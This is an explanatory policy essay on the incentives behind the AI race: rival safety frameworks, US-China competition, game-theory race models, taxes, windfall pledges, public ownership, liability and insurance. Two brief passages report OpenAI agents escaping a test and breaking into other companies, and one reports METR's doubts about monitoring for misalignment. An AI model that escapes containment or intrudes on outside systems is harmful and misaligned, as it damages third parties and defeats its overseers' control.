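Departing employees know things that outsiders do not, and they usually give up unvested shares, so they had a financial reason to stay. But satisfied employees rarely say so publicly, and two resignations are weak evidence of what thousands of colleagues think. Profit may drive both the race that Coxon blamed and the culture that Robinson blamed, but so may a wish to be first or a sincere belief that a rival would be more reckless. Coxon and Hubinger broadly agreed about the risk but reached different decisions.

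The research group METR examined Anthropic's evidence more systematically in an October review. Anthropic had concluded in its July 2026 risk report that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

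METR based part of its criticism on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence implied. Anthropic had shown an outside group material that made it look worse, as we would expect a responsible company to do if Amodei's argument is right. But if the risk is low only because capabilities are limited, it will not stay low if they keep growing, and Anthropic was still developing more capable models. The review doesn't show that profit was the reason, since safety researchers might have failed to find better methods even with unlimited time.

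### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Both companies have written safety frameworks that set out the dangers they test for and the precautions they take. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies could no longer do useful safety research.

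Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

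Such terms have a sensible rationale. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to write malicious software, refusing to release an equally capable model may protect nobody and drive away the careful company's customers. This reasoning is much weaker for accidents inside a company, because a second dangerous system can fail independently of the first.

These terms can also lead companies to loosen their precautions one after another. Suppose two developers each test a new model for eight weeks. Each is willing to test for one week less than its rival, but neither will cut first. Both keep to eight weeks unless a mistake or a deadline leads one to cut its tests to six. The other can then go to five, the first to four, and so on. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more careful than its rival would prevent this, as long as OpenAI judges the rival's precautions correctly. But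 it makes that judgement itself, usually with incomplete information and when a delay would cost it money.

### Why one decision reveals so little about motives

A company that cares only about profit and one that cares mainly about safety will often do the same thing. Someone who thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be either might expect a profit-focused company to shelve a misbehaving model 60 percent of the time and a safety-focused one to do so 90 percent of the time. Learning that OpenAI shelved such a model should raise that person's confidence that it is safety-focused from 50 to only 60 percent.

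A long, expensive delay that mainly protected people who were not the company's customers would be more revealing. If the first kind of company would accept such a delay 5 percent of the time and the second kind 50 percent, seeing one should raise confidence that the company is the second kind from 50 to 91 percent. Pauses of a few weeks after an embarrassing breach are much weaker evidence.

A company may rush a release because it fears losing revenue, but a company with no investors could also rush because it believed that its rivals were dangerous or that patients were waiting for cures. To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need to know which options managers considered, what they expected each to cost, and what they chose when the safer option was less profitable. Companies rarely publish such records. The SoftBank agreement is unusual because it stated in advance how much money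 depended on the decision.

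## What governments expect to gain from leading in AI

Governments would have reasons to want fast AI progress even if AI companies didn't care about profit. They hope AI will bring economic growth and tax revenue, military and intelligence advantage, control of supply chains, and the power to set standards that other countries adopt. Many countries can enjoy some of these gains at once, so a government has to race only for the gains that another country could take from it.

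### Which gains countries can share

Countries can share most of the economic growth from AI, because a hospital or factory that uses it becomes more productive wherever the developer is based. Suppose AI adds 2 percent to output in a $30 trillion economy whose government collects a quarter of output in tax. The government would collect an extra $150 billion a year, even if all the AI were foreign. If developers earned $100 billion a year in profit there, taxing it at the US federal rate of 21 percent would raise $21 billion. Governments could compete for that $21 billion, but it is only about a seventh of the revenue from growth. The comparison changes if a foreign monopolist can charge so much for its AI that most of the gain leaves the country.

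Military advantage is relative. If AI makes two rival armies twice as effective, neither has gained on the other, and both have paid for it. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", which only one country can be.

| What a government wants | What countries can share | What one country gains at another's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and tax revenue | Higher productivity and better medicine | Developers' profits and the tax on them |
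| Military and intelligence advantage | Fewer accidents and better defences against criminals | Superiority over a rival |
| Control of supply chains | A reliable supply of chips and power | The ability to cut a rival off |
| Power to set standards | Products that work together | The choice of whose rules and products others use |

The United States and China each control something the other needs. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which go into electronics and weapons. According to CNAS, a country with a large share of the world's AI market could also use its customers' dependence as economic leverage.

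### What the United States has done

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, titled "Winning the Race", seeks some gains that depend on beating other countries and some that don't. It instructs agencies to look for federal rules that hinder AI and to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving it AI-related funds. It promotes American open-weight models partly because they could become global standards. It also identifies slow adoption as the main obstacle to AI's full potential, more than any shortage of good models. Helping American hospitals use existing AI would bring much of the economic benefit without a race against other countries.

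The military aims are more competitive. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the memorandum should help ensure "technological overmatch against every adversary". It directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to build secure computing facilities for future ones.

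The memorandum requires agencies to use several suppliers, which protects them from depending on one company and gives the government a reason to keep several American developers at the frontier. Agencies must also make sure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model it had supplied might therefore need permission to switch the model off.

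When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump replied the next day that he did not want to give up the American lead and that winning would help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass major safety laws before a serious incident. Trump also increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

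The US government has also begun to take a direct share of the industry's gains. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to the company. In December Trump said the United States would take 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue from sales of its H200 chip to China. A government that owns shares in a company, or takes a cut of its sales, earns more when the company grows and has to weigh that income when it regulates. The H200 arrangement also creates a conflict between two of the government's aims, because the sales that raise money also give China, a rival, better chips.

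### What China and the European Union want

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In May 2024 the state set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, to reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption, with a target of more than 70 percent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

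Amazon alone plans to spend more than four times as much in 2026 as the chip fund will invest over many years. But that comparison leaves out spending by local governments, state banks and Chinese companies, so it is a poor measure of China's total spending on AI.

European leaders mainly want to depend less on other countries. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, costing about €30 billion. That is less than a fifth of Alphabet's capital spending budget for 2026. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, von der Leyen said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more.

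Europe can become more independent without making the United States or China less so, and a computing centre that serves European hospitals need not speed up the race to build the most advanced AI. But its builders will have to buy scarce chips, and a European developer that used the centre to train a leading model would join that race.

### How a boom ties a government to speed

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money goes on imports, which support production abroad. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported equipment, the project directly adds only $3 billion to American output.

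Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when it includes the stock market boom. People tend to spend more when their shares rise in value. If they spend an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar of gains, a $5 trillion gain adds $150 billion a year to their spending. A fall in share prices would reduce spending.

In an economy of a little over $30 trillion, 0.6 percent is nearly $200 billion a year. That is enough to worry a president before an election, but far less than the output lost in a severe recession. Furman also found the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large", so much of the present benefit comes from building and financing AI rather than using it.

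Construction adds to economic growth only while it is increasing. If companies spend $800 billion on data centres in each of two years, that spending supports the same amount of output in both years but adds nothing to growth in the second. A fall in spending would subtract from growth. A government that wants the boom to keep lifting growth therefore needs companies to spend more every year.

However, slower progress at the frontier wouldn't have to stop construction. Developers could use new data centres to serve customers and do safety research while training more capable models at a slower pace. The stock market is harder to protect, because many share prices depend on expectations of fast progress.

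Governments also face pressure from voters who are wary of AI. CNAS cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite. By autumn 2026, politicians in both American parties were distancing themselves from data centres over concerns about electricity bills, water and farmland, although Trump continued to support the centres.

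### When a trailing country gambles on safety

National rivals might behave differently from companies because they may fear each other's success. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Each can deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version improves a country's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both.

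The result depends on how far behind the trailing country is and on its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. In this example with invented numbers, a country values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's victory at 0.4.

| The country's position | If it is careful | If it cuts corners | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Rival wins | 5% victory, 30% disaster | 0.40 | 0.31 |
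| Somewhat behind | Rival wins | 30% victory, 30% disaster | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Level | 50% victory | 60% victory, 30% disaster | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Only a country that is somewhat behind gambles. A country far behind has too little chance of winning for the gamble to be worthwhile, and a country level with its rival can win without taking the risk. If the rivalry is less bitter, so that the country somewhat behind values its rival's victory at 0.7, it is careful too, because gambling is then worth only 0.58.

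American chip controls could make the race to build advanced AI safer or more dangerous. If they leave China so far behind that it can't win by taking risks, it has less reason to take them. If the two countries were level and the controls put China only slightly behind, they may encourage it to cut corners, and the United States might take greater risks in response.

Better safety technology can also increase the danger. Suppose the country somewhat behind values its rival's victory at 0.6. Deploying the technology is worth 0.54, less than 0.6, so the country holds back. If new research halves the chance of disaster from 30 to 15 percent, and the rival wins in the cases that no longer end in disaster, deploying is worth 0.63. The country now deploys the technology, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 percent. If a country would deploy the technology anyway, further safety improvements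 only reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already willing to take the risk.

### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the team with the highest score always wins. In the extended model, luck also affects who wins, and a race is "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

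The table gives the chance of disaster when neither country knows its own capability, losing is as bad as a disaster, and the largest possible gap in capability equals the capability a country gains by dropping every precaution. The figures come from Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula.

| Chance of winning with a lead of half the largest gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 73% | 0% |
| 88% | 25% |
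| 99% | 42% |
| 100% | 50% |

When luck matters a great deal, dropping precautions improves a country's chances of winning too little to justify the danger, but even a slight advantage is worth a lot when the leader always wins. If both countries minded losing half as much, they would take every precaution in all four cases.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning about a rival can either calm the race or make it worse, depending on how wide the gap is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. They recall that fear of a German bomb helped drive the American nuclear programme. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

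The race is also more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter nearly as much as the winner's. Each country then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. This could apply to AI, since a country that loses the race can still run dangerous systems.

### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

Whether an American slowdown would let China take the lead depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. If the United States were six months ahead and halved its speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up in a year. With a two-year lead, the United States could keep to the slower pace for four years before China caught up.

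China might also slow down without meaning to. If half of its progress comes from following American work, an American developer working at half speed would reduce China's speed by a quarter. It would then take China two years to close a six-month gap.

The evidence on the size of the United States' lead over China is mixed. Moonshot's open-weight model rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks in 2026, which suggests a lead of months. But in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country with good models and few chips can match a rival's latest product but be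 unable to run as many copies of it or as many experiments. If Bessent is right about chips, the United States has more room to slow down than people who fear losing its lead suggest, at least while the export controls hold.

The claim also depends on what China wants. Its AI Plus plan is mostly about using AI, and a government with that goal might accept a limit on the most dangerous systems. On a visit to Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's position even with Xi's. But a leader can say such things without acting on them, and China's investment in its own chips suggests that it intends to compete for a long time.

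Chinese officials could also suspect an American offer to slow down. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, recounts reporting in China's *Global Times* that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as ways to contain China. Neither outlet is independent, but the suspicion is easy to understand, because a limit that kept every country at its current level would preserve the American lead.

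Finally, Americans would have to know whether China had slowed down. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is using its chips to train a new model or to serve customers. A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when each side doubts that the other has stopped and is slow to find out, both can keep racing even though each would prefer that both stop.

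### The case for each side

Supporters of rapid AI development can make their case without assuming that China is reckless. If AI gives the leader a lasting military advantage, a country that wrongly trusts its rival may be unable to correct the mistake. A large lead can also make development safer, because the leader can pause to take precautions without falling behind. Bessent adds that attackers are already using dangerous Chinese models, and that better American models are the best defence.

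People can support a slowdown without trusting China. A lead makes AI safer only if the leading country eventually uses it to be careful, and a government that thinks any delay helps China never will. Racing also gives China a reason to speed up. If nobody can control the resulting system, the country that built it gains nothing by being first.

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about slowing AI development, because one thinks a Chinese lead would be much worse than the other does. Suppose a country that races has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if there is none, an 80 percent chance of finishing ahead. Slowing down lowers these chances to 10 and 50 percent. If the country values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, it should slow down if it values its rival's success at more than about 0.66. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 40 percent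 at full speed and 20 percent at the slower pace, that threshold falls to about 0.29.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Within a week, after Xi's visit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

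Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into other companies after escaping a test, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A government may also be reluctant to report an accident that reveals how capable its systems are.

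Before a further summit in November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement would reduce a danger both countries face, but it leaves them free to compete over everything else. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met.

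None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. An agreement that did would probably have to give the trailing country something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both sides may keep to such a pact without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for leading are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range. By contrast, American chip controls currently withhold technology from China without offering it anything for restraint.

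## Proposals to change what developers stand to gain or lose

Governments can change developers' incentives without dictating how fast they develop AI. Some proposals would reduce the profits developers can expect from advanced AI, some would reduce the reward for being first, and others would make it more expensive to cause harm or to move quickly.

### When a profits tax slows the race

In the simplest contest, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of everything the developers spend. If the government taxes the winner's profit at a rate t and lets nobody deduct what they spent on the contest, a developer's expected profit is

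(1 − t)V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

As before, V is the prize, x is the developer's own spending and Y is its rivals'. The tax has the same effect as a smaller prize, so each of n developers spends

x = (1 − t)V(n − 1) ÷ n²

and a 25 percent tax cuts spending by 25 percent. If developers can deduct every dollar they spend, expected profit becomes

(1 − t) × [V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x]

The tax now reduces both the gain and the cost by a quarter. The most profitable level of spending therefore stays the same, and the race doesn't slow. The results below are for three developers and a prize of $6 trillion.

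| | No tax | 25% tax, no deductions | 25% tax, full deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $4 trillion | $3 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $1.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Expected profit of each developer | $0.67 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

The developers are equally well off under both taxes, but the government collects three times as much from the one without deductions, because the developers spend $1 trillion less on the contest.

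Real tax systems fall between these cases, partly because a company can use a deduction only if it has profits. Alphabet can deduct the cost of a failed AI project from its profits on search, but a developer with no other business may never be able to deduct that cost. If only the winner can deduct its costs, each developer in the example spends $1.16 trillion, 13 percent less than without the tax. An ordinary profits tax may therefore restrain an independent developer more than one that belongs to a profitable conglomerate.

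American tax law is close to the full-deduction case for profitable companies. Bonus depreciation lets them deduct the cost of equipment early instead of spreading it over the equipment's life. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) counts this among the tax preferences that help fund the boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

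A tax rise that takes effect later would reduce spending more. If a company deducts its chips at today's federal rate of 21 percent and expects to pay 40 percent on the eventual profits, it spends about 24 percent less on the race. This works only if the company believes that a future government will keep the higher rate.

A tax can also target the prize instead of profits in general. In Gan's model, a flat tax on everything a developer earns has no effect on speed, because the prize remains the same fraction of the total. If a tax instead took half of the prize and left developers' other profits alone, Gan's formula implies that racing developers would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by at least about 5.8 percentage points, down from 8.3 without the tax. Such a tax would have to fall mainly on exceptional profits, which the tax authority would have to distinguish from ordinary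 ones.

A tax on revenue avoids the problem of deductions because it ignores costs. It would also take money from developers long before they won anything. At 5 percent, it would have cost Anthropic about $580 million in the second quarter of 2026, whether or not the company made a profit. The tax would discourage research, including useful research, so people who think developers already keep too little of the value they create would object to it.

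Most political support for taxing AI has little to do with the pace of development. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so Ramzanali warns that the government could lose revenue even as the economy grows if AI replaces workers. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in the most contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests that taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. A tax could raise that money without slowing AI development.

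### A promise to give the windfall away

Companies could also limit their own gains. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. The full report from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre behind the idea, defines a windfall as income above a substantial fraction of world output, such as 1 percent. The obligation rises in brackets, like an income tax.

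| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next bracket and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit.

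The promise has a low expected cost. If the company has a 1 percent chance of reaching that point and would then pay $488 billion every year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. With a flat discount rate of 10 percent, the cost is closer to $1 billion, which is still small for a company with such prospects. However, the company would owe little until its profits were enormous. If world output is $125 trillion, a company that earns $500 billion a year owes only $3.75 billion, less than 1 percent of its profit.

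O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI, including to countries that could not tax the winner. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether the clause would also make a race safer. They add it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams cut back on safety precautions to finish first. Companies get some satisfaction from the winner's donations even if they lose, so losing is less bad and they have less reason to take risks to win.

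The table gives results for two companies that know each other's capabilities, calculated from Bova and colleagues' formulas. In these calculations, losing is as bad as a disaster, and the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a company gains by dropping every precaution. In the last column, winning and keeping everything is worth 1.

| Pledge | Value to the companies of each donated dollar | Chance of disaster | Expected result for each company |
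|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% | 0.29 |
| Half of profits | 80 cents | 25% | 0.49 |
| Half of profits | 40 cents | 31% | 0.31 |
| Half of profits | Nothing | 42% | 0.15 |

A company that values a donated dollar at even 40 cents gains by signing the donation pledge, because the lower risk outweighs the money it gives away. Bova and colleagues find that companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. But if companies care only about their own profits, the pledge makes the race no safer, for the same reason that a fully deductible tax fails. Each reduces both the value of winning and the amount a company risks by cutting corners.

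Sharing profits with rivals would make disaster less likely even if companies were selfish. If the two companies agreed that the winner would give the loser 30 percent of its profit, the chance of disaster would fall from 42 to 26 percent. Competition authorities might object, since an agreement between competitors to share profits looks a lot like a cartel.

It is harder to tell whether companies would treat a distant promise as binding. O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would allow such a promise, because courts judge a donation by what directors could expect it to cost when they agreed to it. They compare the promise to share options. Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that didn't make the decision to grant them improper.

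Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw from a commitment to donate profits once they knew who was ahead. Suppose the leading company has such a small lead that it would otherwise accept a 70 percent chance of disaster, and it values a donated dollar at 40 cents. A clause committing every company to donate 85 percent of its profits would let the leader take full precautions and raise its expected result from 0.30 to 0.49.

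This reason to keep the promise disappears when the race ends. The winner then has its profits, and paying no longer makes it safer because the danger has passed. It could look for loopholes, move profits to a company that never signed, or refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which the company removed long before anyone could have reached the original limit.

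Doubt about whether the winner will pay weakens the clause, even if the winner would pay. In the example with donations worth 40 cents on the dollar, suppose each company thinks its rival has only a 50 percent chance of honouring a pledge of half its profits, and thinks the same of itself. The chance of disaster is then 38 percent instead of 31. Payments that begin early would be more convincing than a promise about 2060, but they would also cost more.

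An agreement would also need all the leading developers to take part. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed, so that nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. But this means any one developer can block the agreement by refusing to sign.

### Giving the public a share

By mid-2026, politicians and some developers were discussing public ownership of AI companies. President Trump said in June that he would talk to companies about making the American public "essentially" a partner. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for this. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to US public funds.

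A stake of 5 percent in OpenAI, at a valuation of $850 billion, would be worth about $125 for each American. The stake would hardly affect the company's pace, because a shareholder with no votes receives part of the profits and bears the same part of the costs, as a government does when it taxes profits and lets companies deduct all their costs. On paper, the 21 percent federal tax on profits already gives the public a larger nonvoting share than Altman's plan would. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

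Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes as well. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales. The shares would go into a fund that would own half of each company and could not sell its stake. The president would appoint, and the Senate confirm, a seven-member board that could oppose dangerous projects or decisions that would destroy many jobs. Companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest, and the bill includes rules to stop them moving abroad.

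Sanders estimated that the fund would at first pay about $1,000 per person a year. That would cost about $340 billion a year. The bill allows yearly payments of 5 percent of the fund's value, so the fund would have to hold $6.8 trillion of shares and the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion. OpenAI, at $850 billion, and Anthropic, at an expected $1.5 trillion, were together worth less than a fifth of that. The estimate therefore depends on the AI businesses of much larger companies. The money would also have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

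The best argument that such a fund would slow the race is that it would own half of every developer. When one developer takes profits from another, the fund gains on one holding what it loses on the other. It would therefore have no reason to finance business stealing, and it would have a strong reason to avoid an accident that ruined all its companies at once. If it controlled them and cared about their joint value, it would choose a pace close to the one Gan calculates for a common rule.

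But the fund's board would answer to politicians, who may want rapid development for other reasons. A president who wanted to beat China could appoint directors who agreed. The fund's income would also depend on the companies' success, which could make the government reluctant to regulate them. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that developers may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit. Sanders's bill would at least prohibit the fund from bailing companies out.

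Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, but the broader idea has support elsewhere. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has called for a public stake in AI, according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax*. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the proceeds. These plans mainly address who benefits from AI. Without voting control, they would leave developers' reasons to hurry largely unchanged.

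### Publishing every advance at once

Gan considers an extreme way to remove the reward for being first, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. They all then work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together, so extra research doesn't improve any developer's odds of winning.

Publication also makes each developer take into account more of the danger it causes. When three developers share a frontier, one can save itself a month only by saving the others a month too, so speeding up adds the whole group's hazard instead of a third of it. Each developer then accepts the same delays as it would under a common rule, even though nobody has set a speed limit.

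Delayed publication removes only part of the competition. A developer that publishes its findings after three months keeps a three-month head start and slightly better odds of winning the prize. It can also keep its most valuable research private. An inspector can more easily check that a company has published a paper than that it has withheld nothing. Even with complete publication, a developer with twice as many chips as its rivals could use a new method sooner.

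Foreign developers can read published findings too. If American companies publish everything and Chinese companies do not, the Americans give away their lead and learn nothing in return. American companies could avoid this by sharing only with each other, but thousands of researchers at competing firms would have to keep the results from leaking.

Another objection to open publication, which Gan's model leaves out, is the risk of misuse. Instructions for building an AI system that finds flaws in software are as useful to criminals as to a rival developer. Amodei's proposals for regulation would instead require developers to protect their model weights, the numbers that make a model work, against theft. Releasing weights is different from publishing research, and a company can do it while keeping its training methods secret. But the two policies are still in tension, because a more dangerous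 model strengthens the case both for ending the race and for keeping the details private.

Full publication would also remove much of companies' financial incentive to do research. In Gan's model, capability research would nearly stop, as it does under the common rule, and patients and customers would wait longer for its benefits. Governments could fund research that companies no longer found profitable, but they would then have to decide how fast it should proceed.

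### Making companies pay for harm

Liability makes it riskier for developers to pursue profits carelessly, without reducing the profits they could earn. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can show it was careless. In principle, this gives it a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A 2024 EU directive applies strict liability to defective software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026, but only for certain kinds of harm to individuals.

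Liability also avoids a weakness of relying on shared danger. In Tan's model, the cost of a catastrophe that ruins both rivals cancels out, but damages that only the company at fault must pay do not.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $300 billion. A safety measure that halves the chance is worth $1.5 billion a year to the potential victims but only $0.5 billion to the developer, because it can lose no more than its $100 billion. If the measure costs $1 billion a year, the developer won't pay for it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The problem grows with the size of the disaster, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

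Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose experts expect a thousand accidents of a certain kind for every one that causes a $10 trillion catastrophe. If a company pays an extra $10 billion for each small accident, a thousand payments would cover the cost of the catastrophe in amounts the company can afford. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents might qualify as a near miss, since it did far less damage than a similar escape could cause.

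Courts would have hardly any data for estimating how often small accidents turn into large ones. A $10 billion award for an accident that did $50 million of damage would be 200 times the ordinary compensation, but the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more are constitutional. Such large penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. And some catastrophes might happen without smaller accidents first.

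Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay before anything goes wrong. If the developer in the example must insure itself for the full $300 billion, a fair premium is $3 billion a year. An insurer that charges according to risk will cut the premium by $1.5 billion if the developer halves the chance of an accident, so the developer now has a reason to buy the $1 billion safety measure.

Insurance instead weakens the incentive to be careful if the insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one and charges both $3 billion. The safety measure then saves the developer nothing, whereas without insurance it was worth $0.5 billion a year. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, set conditions, make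 it pay part of each loss, refuse to cover it, or fund safety research. But they have also competed for customers by charging too little, or encouraged clients to avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information.

Trout finds more room for improvement where liability and customers put too little pressure on companies, as with catastrophes that mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Whether insurers achieve it depends on the kind of risk, who buys and sells the policy, and how much insurers compete. Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement that would lead to a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the developers would own this insurer jointly, which would give each a financial reason to care whether the others were safe. A single insurer also couldn't lose customers to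 a cheaper, less demanding rival.

The requirement would prohibit a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because no outsider would then check the developer's risks. Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurer to appear without government intervention. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

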